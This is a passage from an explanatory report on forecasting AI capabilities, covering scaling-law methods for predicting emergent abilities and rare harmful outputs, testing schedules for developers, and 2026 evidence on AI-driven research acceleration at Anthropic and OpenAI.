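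A developer who has trained only the first three models can't tell these tests apart. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score of 25% is more than 8 points either way, so the 26% isn't evidence of improvement. Even with a perfect forecast of the largest model's loss, the developer wouldn't know whether it would score 79% or 28%. Once a model has scored 44% on test X, the largest model's score is much easier to forecast. The second step therefore fails while scores are still flat, which is when a warning would be most useful.

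### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of this approach. The company fitted the loss formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results, and the forecast was very close. The loss was measured on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data.

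OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It skipped the separate loss step and used a formula for the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

$$-\,\text{average}\big[\ln(\text{pass rate})\big]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

If the formula's left-hand side falls from 4 to 2 to 1 as compute grows, a typical pass rate rises from about 2% to 14% to 37%. This rise looks like a jump on an ordinary chart, but the formula gives a straight line on a suitable scale.

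OpenAI registered these forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate, and most of the others did almost as well, though GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI could make such forecasts only for problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given many tries. The results are therefore good evidence that a developer can extend a visible trend a thousandfold, but they aren't evidence about problems that the small models always fail. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

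GPT-4 did well on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones. Anyone who had extended that trend would have forecast a poor score. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man pays $10 for a 10% chance of winning $50, and he wins. The right answer is still no, because the bet returned only $5 on average. But the prompt first shows solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that scores may fall as models grow when a wrong answer fits the patterns of language better than the right one, because this misleads a larger and more confident model more consistently.

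OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict". Since then, researchers have tried several ways of seeing past the flat region.

### Counting rare successes

A model that appears to fail completely may succeed once in 10,000 tries. Suppose four models of increasing size have the pass rates in this table:

| Pass rate | Expected right answers to 100 questions, tried once each | Expected successes in 100,000 tries |
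|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 10,000 |

The ordinary test would give scores of about 0, 0, 1 and 10, which look like a sudden rise after two failures. With 100,000 tries, the tester can see that even the smallest model sometimes succeeds, and that each model succeeds ten times as often as the next smaller one.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a forecasting method called PassUntil. A model attempts a question until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 tries, and the researchers divide the number of successes by the number of tries. They then fit

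$$\text{pass rate}\approx e^{-c\,N^{-\alpha}}$$

where N is the number of parameters. The formula follows from the loss law if an answer counts only when every token is right, as in the scoring argument of the previous section.

The team trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on code mixed with general text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the results of one with 2.4 billion. For the more refined forecasts, they fitted each question separately:

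| Test | Training text | Forecast pass rate | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first forecast missed the actual value by 0.05%, the figure the paper highlights, and the last missed by 19%. On Emoji Movie, a simpler fit to the average of all the questions came closer, within 9%. The 0.05% result was probably partly luck, but even the worst forecast would be useful to someone who otherwise saw only a score of zero.

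Hu and colleagues' forecast covered only a short range, though. They gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model the forecast was based on. No actual pass rate was above 6%, so the test didn't cover the steep part of the curve.

Stopping after so few successes also inflates the estimates. If the true pass rate is 0.01%, stopping at the first success and dividing one by the number of tries gives, on average, about nine times the true rate, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. Waiting for a second success reduces the average to about twice the true rate. Testers can reduce the error further by waiting for more successes, but at that rate each one takes another 10,000 tries on average.

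PassUntil needs a task on which random guessing almost never works. On a four-option question, even a model without the relevant ability succeeds within a few tries by guessing.

Some trends also bend as models grow. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks designed with unusual patterns in their examples, and on five of them improvement sped up with size, which is inconsistent with the formula. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. The team showed mathematically that improvement on tasks with many steps should slow down on this scale, because the hardest step eventually limits performance. To explain the speed-up, they suggest instead that a model may contain more than one mechanism for solving the same task.

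To see why this would defeat a forecast, suppose a model can use either of two mechanisms and its pass rate is that of the better one:

| Relative size | Pass rate with mechanism 1 | Pass rate with mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 4% | 36% |

Both mechanisms follow the formula exactly, but the second improves faster. The two small models show only the trend of mechanism 1, so a forecaster would predict 4% for the large model and be wrong by a factor of nine. Hu and colleagues found that a curve with two mechanisms fitted their results better. However, they fitted it afterwards, didn't use it to predict anything, and didn't look inside the models for the mechanisms.

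### Bringing the rise forward with fine-tuning

Another way to predict a jump while scores are still flat is to fine-tune small models, which means training them on the task itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, meaning when they were weaker, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning examples the researchers used, the earlier the improvement began.

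Snell and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the rise begins at a loss of 2.3 with 10,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 100. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the starting point by 0.1, so with five examples we would expect the rise to begin at about 1.97. Their formula is slightly more flexible, with the starting point depending on a power of the logarithm of the number of examples.

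They tested it on OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training. The forecasts used only the 3-billion models, which scored at or near chance, and the larger ones showed where the rise really began. To find out how early a forecast could work, the team then removed the strongest of the 3-billion copies one by one:

| Test | Compute at which the rise began, relative to the strongest model needed for a forecast |
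|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical judgments) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as correct if it came within 0.1 units of loss, which isn't very strict. In another experiment, the researchers converted a loss gap of about 0.15 into an increase from 70 to 325 billion parameters, so with an error of 0.1, the ability could appear in a much smaller or larger model than expected. Many of the forecasts had smaller errors, but one on GSM8K failed even though an earlier one, with less data, had succeeded.

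Snell and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Before fine-tuning, Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them, and the largest, at 70 billion parameters, passed 0.16%. After fine-tuning the models, Snell and colleagues forecast that ordinary prompting would start to work at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The result shows that fine-tuning shifts the rise on a harder task too, but they couldn't check the forecast because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model.

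Nobody knows exactly why the shift occurs. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that more pre-training would bring anyway, or it might expose an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, because a little training on one task may not improve all of them.

### Forecasts from public models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models, but they can test the many that others have released. However, the same amount of compute produces more ability in some model families than in others, depending for example on the training text. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore uses scores on ordinary benchmarks in place of compute.

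One study collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first number is roughly general ability, while the second gives more weight to reasoning and the third to programming. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The study then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a harder task from its three numbers, much as an item response model does from a single ability.

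The researchers fitted the curves to the 47 weaker models and checked them against the 30 stronger ones. The curves correctly forecast when scores would climb on four tasks from the list of supposedly emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, even though many of the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. With so many models, the researchers could also see smooth curves where earlier studies, with about five models each, had shown jumps.

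Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted the newer models' scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old results, because the researchers couldn't adjust the formulas after seeing the new scores.

Another test used models no better than GPT-3.5 to forecast how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, on tasks that take many rounds of action. The forecast was accurate, and programming ability mattered a lot. But it used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, which nobody could have had before OpenAI trained it. The check on 20 newer models also relied on those models' own scores. To forecast an untrained model's score, one would first have to predict its general ability from its training compute and the results of earlier models in its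 family, and any error in that step would carry over to the final forecast.

The method also depends on benchmarks where models still score differently. Several of the eight, such as MMLU and GSM8K, are now too easy for the strongest systems, so a forecaster would have to replace them with harder ones and fit the curves again.

### Rare behaviours in heavy use

A behaviour can also seem to appear suddenly when more people use the same model. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly produce none, but a million queries will produce them at least once about 63% of the time.

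Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, forecast such failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hadn't done so yet. Some queries are far riskier than others, so they looked at the ten riskiest in the test and extended the trend. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima. If Q(n) is the risk that only one query in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) falls as a power law in n. For example, it might shrink by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries:

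| Number of queries | Expected risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

The team tried this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted all the queries instead of only the riskiest underestimated it 72% of the time.

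Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a developer can sometimes tell whether to expect a failure once a year or every day. For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

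These forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Attackers adapt, and users find new uses for a model, so this assumption may fail quickly. The method also doesn't predict how a larger model will behave. A developer could try measuring how the worst-query risk changes from one model size to the next, but Jones and colleagues didn't test that.

### How often task forecasts fail

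Multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast even when a model's knowledge improves steadily. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the wrong options. A model answers by choosing the option to which it gives the highest probability, so the score depends on all the options. Consider one question as models grow:

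| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of strongest wrong option | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | Right |
| Medium | 4% | 5% | Wrong |
| Large | 8% | 4% | Right |

The probabilities are low because the model could also continue with text that isn't one of the options. The probability of the right option doubles each time, but the answer is scored as right, then wrong, then right again.

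Schaeffer and colleagues checked how common this is with five model families and 12 benchmarks. On a set of difficult school science questions, they calculated how closely each question's result correlated with compute. For the logarithm of the right option's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right option with the wrong ones, that share fell to about 40%, and when they counted only right and wrong answers, it fell further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The Brier score is smooth but didn't help, so a smooth scoring rule does not always make a result predictable.

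One proposal is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. An easier remedy may be to average over many questions, since a question that models briefly get wrong can cancel out one they briefly get right. Averaging won't help if the wrong options mislead models in the same direction on many questions, as in the Hindsight Neglect task.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to find out how often scores on whole tests are hard to forecast. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and closely followed the expected formula. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

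The study counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss gave a straight line, so its 61% figure doesn't mean that 61% of all forecasts will fail. Some of the tasks with sudden rises might fit an S-shaped curve. But an S-shaped curve is hard to extend from its flat part, so a good fit after the rise wouldn't have helped a forecaster.

Small changes to the experiment could also affect whether scores followed a predictable trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a reading test, one study found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

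The choice of text for measuring loss can change the forecast. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when loss was measured on ordinary web pages, but worse when it was measured on computer code. Forecasters therefore can't apply a loss figure to a new model without checking that the training text and the measuring text are comparable.

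### How small can the smaller models be?

Some of the earlier failures may have come from badly tuned small models. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million.

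The researchers fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. That many trials is practical because the models are so small. They estimate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

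Loss laws do hold for very small models, contrary to the common view, but using them for long forecasts is still risky. The value of E, the lowest possible loss, hardly affects predictions for small models but matters a great deal for large ones. Fitting the law to separate samples of runs gave widely varying estimates of E.

In the example at the start of this section, E was 1.7. Suppose another forecaster sets E at 1.5, A at 1.2 and a at 0.117. The two laws agree to within 0.01 on the three smallest models, a difference too small to notice in the data. But with a million units of compute, the first gives a loss of 1.83 and the second 1.74, which correspond to scores of 53% and 83% on test Y.

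The study also supports using loss to compare model designs, as long as the training text stays the same. Models with equal loss then tend to have equal abilities, so a design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, even if nobody knows what abilities come with that loss. If the developer changes the training text, this relationship no longer holds. Cho and colleagues' 2025 finding about unreliable task forecasts therefore still stands, and the study cites it as a reason small experiments can't yet predict the results of large ones when the data change.

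### What a forecaster must know beforehand

Each of these methods needs something that may be missing when the concern is a new and dangerous ability:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Furthest range in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates against compute (OpenAI) | Problems that every small model solves occasionally | 1,000 times the compute |
| Rare successes (Hu and colleagues) | A reliable check, and a task that guessing can't solve | About 2.6 times the compute |
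| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Good training examples of the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Public models (Ruan and colleagues) | Benchmark scores for the new model, or a forecast of them | 20 models released after the forecast |
| Rare behaviours (Jones and colleagues) | Test queries like those users will send | Up to 1,000 times the queries, with the same model |

The thousandfold range in the first row applies to abilities that were already visible. For abilities still in the flat region, the published range is only a few times the compute. Snell and colleagues say this range may be too short when the stakes are high.

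All five methods also require the forecaster to choose the task. Someone forecasting whether a model will be able to help with computer attacks can collect suitable problems, fine-tune small models on them and count rare successes, but they can't do this for an ability they haven't thought of. Forecasting a general measure such as loss avoids the choice, but it doesn't show which new tasks the model will be able to do. Researchers might one day be able to use internal progress measures as a warning without a test score, but they would still need to know which mechanism to look for.

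A new training method can make an otherwise good forecast wrong, because the curve from loss to score describes models trained in a particular way. Suppose models with a loss of 2.2 have always scored 25% on some test, and a developer then finds a form of reinforcement learning that raises such a model's score to 60%. The loss law may still be exactly right, but the curve from loss to score no longer applies. Snell and colleagues say that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, might also change the relationship between loss and score.

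Forecasters can partly account for a new method if they can try it on small models first. Ruan and colleagues tested two prompting methods, one that has the model write out its reasoning and one that takes the most common of several answers. From the gains on weaker models, they correctly forecast that writing out the reasoning would help more as models improved. This works only if the method exists when the forecast is made and has some effect on small models. Reinforcement learning may have no effect on problems that small models never solve.

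### Testing during training

A developer who can't forecast an ability well can test for it repeatedly while the model is in training. It makes sense to space the tests by compute, such as at every doubling. On test X, the score rises from 44% to 79% between 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute. Tests at each doubling would show scores of about 44%, 55%, 67% and 77%, so the developer could stop training partway through the rise. If the developer tested only at each tenfold increase, they would learn of the rise only after all of it had happened.

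Even frequent tests leave long gaps. If a model is tested each time its total amount of training doubles, the gap after the last test can cover half of the training. If it is tested only each time the total quadruples, the gap can cover three quarters.

Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a company considers a 50% success rate on some attack dangerous, expects a gain of at most 12 points between tests, and thinks poor elicitation could hide another 15. It should then add safeguards once the measured rate reaches 23%.

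Such a margin doesn't work while the score is flat, because a model just short of a jump may score the same as one far from it. Fine-tuning the partly trained model at each test would help. On the four benchmarks that Snell and colleagues studied, this could have warned of a jump when reaching it still required 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute as had been used so far. If dangerous abilities behave similarly, testing at every doubling of compute would be barely often enough for the worst of these cases. Four fairly simple benchmarks are weak evidence for such a rule, so a cautious developer would test more often.

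OpenAI's 2025 framework ties tests partway through development to forecasts of severe risk, but a forecast made while scores are still flat may show no risk, even if a jump is close. With Astra, the company acted on preliminary tests before it had classified the model. That is how a safety margin should work, but it also means the safeguards depended on having a strong model to test.

A testing schedule based only on pre-training compute would miss gains from later training or a better harness, so developers would also need to test after each major stage of later training and whenever they give a model new tools or a new harness.

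In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If developers published such forecasts along with the results, others could see how often the forecasts miss a jump and by how much. A developer could then base its safety margin on the size of past errors instead of guessing.

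## Have the strongest systems improved steadily or in leaps?

Recent progress looks like a leap on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set, and a steady climb on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two records don't contradict each other. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of Tier 4. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Over nearly the same period, the best score on the index rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 167 (Astra). That is about 16 points a year, close to the average of 14 that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024.

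### How a steady climb can produce a steep score

In the index's formula, the slope is steep for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard. Suppose capability rises by exactly 15 points a year, and two tests both have a difficulty of 157.5. The narrow test has a slope of 0.4 per point and the broad one a slope of 0.1:

| Month | Capability | Score on narrow test | Score on broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
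| −12 | 135 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0 | 150 | 5% | 32% |
| 3 | 153.75 | 18% | 41% |
| 6 | 157.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 161.25 | 82% | 59% |
| 12 | 165 | 95% | 68% |
| 14 | 167.5 | 98% | 73% |

On the narrow test, the score stays near zero for the first year, then rises from 5% to 98% in 14 months, much as Tier 4 scores did. The model's capability never sped up, and the broad test shows nothing unusual.

The example uses a slope that matches Tier 4's two published scores, so it shows only that steady improvement could have produced them. Mathematical ability may also have risen faster than general ability, which an index that averages over many subjects would partly hide. Corrections to the test explain little of the rise. Errors affected 38% of the original problems, and if no system could get credit for those, a score of 5% on the old set means solving about 8% of the sound problems.

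### The faster pace since 2024

Epoch estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 142 in December 2024.

A change of this kind can come from the way an analyst prepares the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore runs its tests on four versions of each record. One includes only models that beat every earlier model, and another includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two give the record a value for every day. One holds the best score flat until a new model beats it, and the other draws a straight line between successive records. Without the straight line, companies that release models more often can appear to be improving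 faster. Epoch reports that its main conclusions held in all four versions.

At about the same time, METR's time horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling roughly every three and a half. Lewis's objection that the two measures might share an artefact still applies. But developers also began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning in 2024, which is an obvious cause of the speed-up.

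Some analysts expected that boost to run out. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for reinforcement learning and 99 for pre-training. Using ten times as much for reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes 100 units, another tenfold increase makes the total about five and a half times as large. If the gains since 2024 came from early increases that added little to total compute, progress should slow in 2026 or 2027. The index showed no slowdown up to September 2026.

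### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. The AECI adds internal benchmarks, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Up to Opus 4.6, the scores of the best Anthropic models had risen along a straight line, by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

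A single model that far above the line could reflect a step, which would leave Anthropic about five months ahead of the old trend, or an acceleration, which would widen the gap with every later model. Anthropic's early estimates of the new rate couldn't settle which it was. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) if it changed at Opus 4.6. The estimates differ so much because there were hardly any models after either date.

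The next evidence, from Claude Opus 4.7, suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Opus 4.7 came out later but scored only 1 point above the earlier trend line, within the margin of error. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so the jump may have come from model size, and Anthropic may otherwise have been improving at its usual pace.

The case for an acceleration was that Anthropic's staff were using the models to build their successors. In February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher said that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos, the average estimate was four times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts these figures because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. He concludes that AI assistance was probably not enough to explain Mythos. Redwood Research's *If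 Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects the fourfold figure and gives a low-confidence guess that the model made staff work about 1.55 times as fast.

By the summer, the public evidence fitted a single jump in ability at least as well as an acceleration. Anthropic also had evidence from models it hadn't released.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the first detailed outside study of this question. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and the company's forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

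METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

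Progress in the comparison period was already fast by the standards of 2023, so this would be a second acceleration. Epoch's index shows no such change, but it tracks the best public models from all companies. Anthropic's progress could speed up without changing the index much if the company were catching up with a rival or not releasing its best models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speedup. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80%, though this estimate is very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the old rate to the new one, which is 1.9 times as fast, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other causes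 probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The models mostly work as assistants to researchers, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and doing parts of each employee's work 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by that much.

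Anthropic's published figures had been rising towards METR's. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. All three figures lie within METR's interval, so they don't show that the pace was still increasing from one document to the next.

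The differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Redwood Research gives as a factor of two. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* recounts that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration. The uncertainty was too large for any measurement to show whether the true figure was above or below two.

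### How much weight can METR's result bear?

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

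METR gives several reasons its estimate might be too high. The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, the kind on which models have improved most. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. And METR may have given too little weight to improvements that did not come from AI assistance. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the latest data and the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real use.

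METR is unusually independent of the companies, though not completely. It relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Its team members also disagreed with each other, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and the headline conclusion is what most of them came to believe.

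I trust the direction of the result more than its size. Anthropic gave METR the data and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have gained from a report of fast progress. But it had also just called on the industry to slow down, and its own public estimate in August had been lower than METR's.

### What outsiders miss when they see only releases

Three of the models in METR's data, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic hadn't released any of them when METR published. These unreleased models make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that.

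In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. On this account, building a larger model produced the jump, and using that model inside the company contributed to the faster growth afterwards. A rate of 1.63 is within METR's interval, so the two readings differ less on the current pace than on how it began.

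Delays before release can also hide an acceleration completely. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 15 points in one year and 30 in the next. During the first year it releases each model a month after training. In the second year it becomes more cautious, and by the end the delay has grown to six months:

| | Best internal model | Best public model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 98.75 |
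| After one year | 115 | 113.75 |
| After two years | 145 | 130 |

The public sees a gain of 15 points in the first year and 16.25 in the second, although progress inside the company has doubled. If the company then releases its best model at once, that release alone raises the public record by 15 points overnight.

Developers now have good reasons to hold models back, such as safety tests or the need for better safeguards, so release delays may well grow as models become more capable. The public may then get some of its first evidence about an unreleased model from something the model has done, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

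Adding unreleased models to the record can introduce a dating error. If an analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, the newest models appear too early on the chart. At 15 points a year, a three-month shift makes a model look almost 4 points further ahead of the trend than it is.

### OpenAI's record of its pre-training loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published later in November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well successive models predict the company's internal code, which OpenAI keeps out of the training data. His table lists each model's log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and converts it into the typical probability a model gives the correct token.

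| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from training after pre-training, including the shift to reasoning models.

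This is almost the reverse of the pattern in Epoch's index. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by about 24 points while the loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss fell fast, but the index kept rising at about its earlier rate. Later training may have added less as pre-training added more, or the benchmarks in the index may have been too easy to show the full gain. Either way, the index can rise steadily even when there are large changes in how developers make progress, and its steady rise doesn't guarantee that the next method will keep the same pace.

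Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR credits AI with a much larger role at Anthropic. Both claims could be correct, because they concern different companies and Pachocki's claim about OpenAI covers only pre-training.

For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems. Pachocki writes that results began to arrive one after another once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. To the mathematicians on the staff, this felt like a sudden transformation. We would expect such a change if the falling loss took the model past a threshold, or if the model improved steadily until it could fully solve problems where partial solutions don't count. OpenAI could not predict the loss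 at which this would happen, and Pachocki says that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would come with which loss.

Some of the apparent pattern might come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and critics worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, a total of 90. If a new method splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 1.00. An uncorrected change could hide real progress just after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the method changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the chart could be an artefact.

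Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text, so it's also hard to say how big a given fall is. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining avoidable loss, about twice the proportion that GPT-4 removed relative to GPT-3.5. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 15%.

Pachocki wants developers to use the measure to set agreed limits on development. They would need to test on the same text and count tokens the same way. Microsoft has already done so with OpenAI's test set and reports a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Google DeepMind researchers point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low loss doesn't establish that a model's answers are accurate.

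### The forecasters' record

Many good forecasters failed to predict AI progress accurately, and they usually underestimated it. If progress has mostly been steady, they should have been able to predict it.

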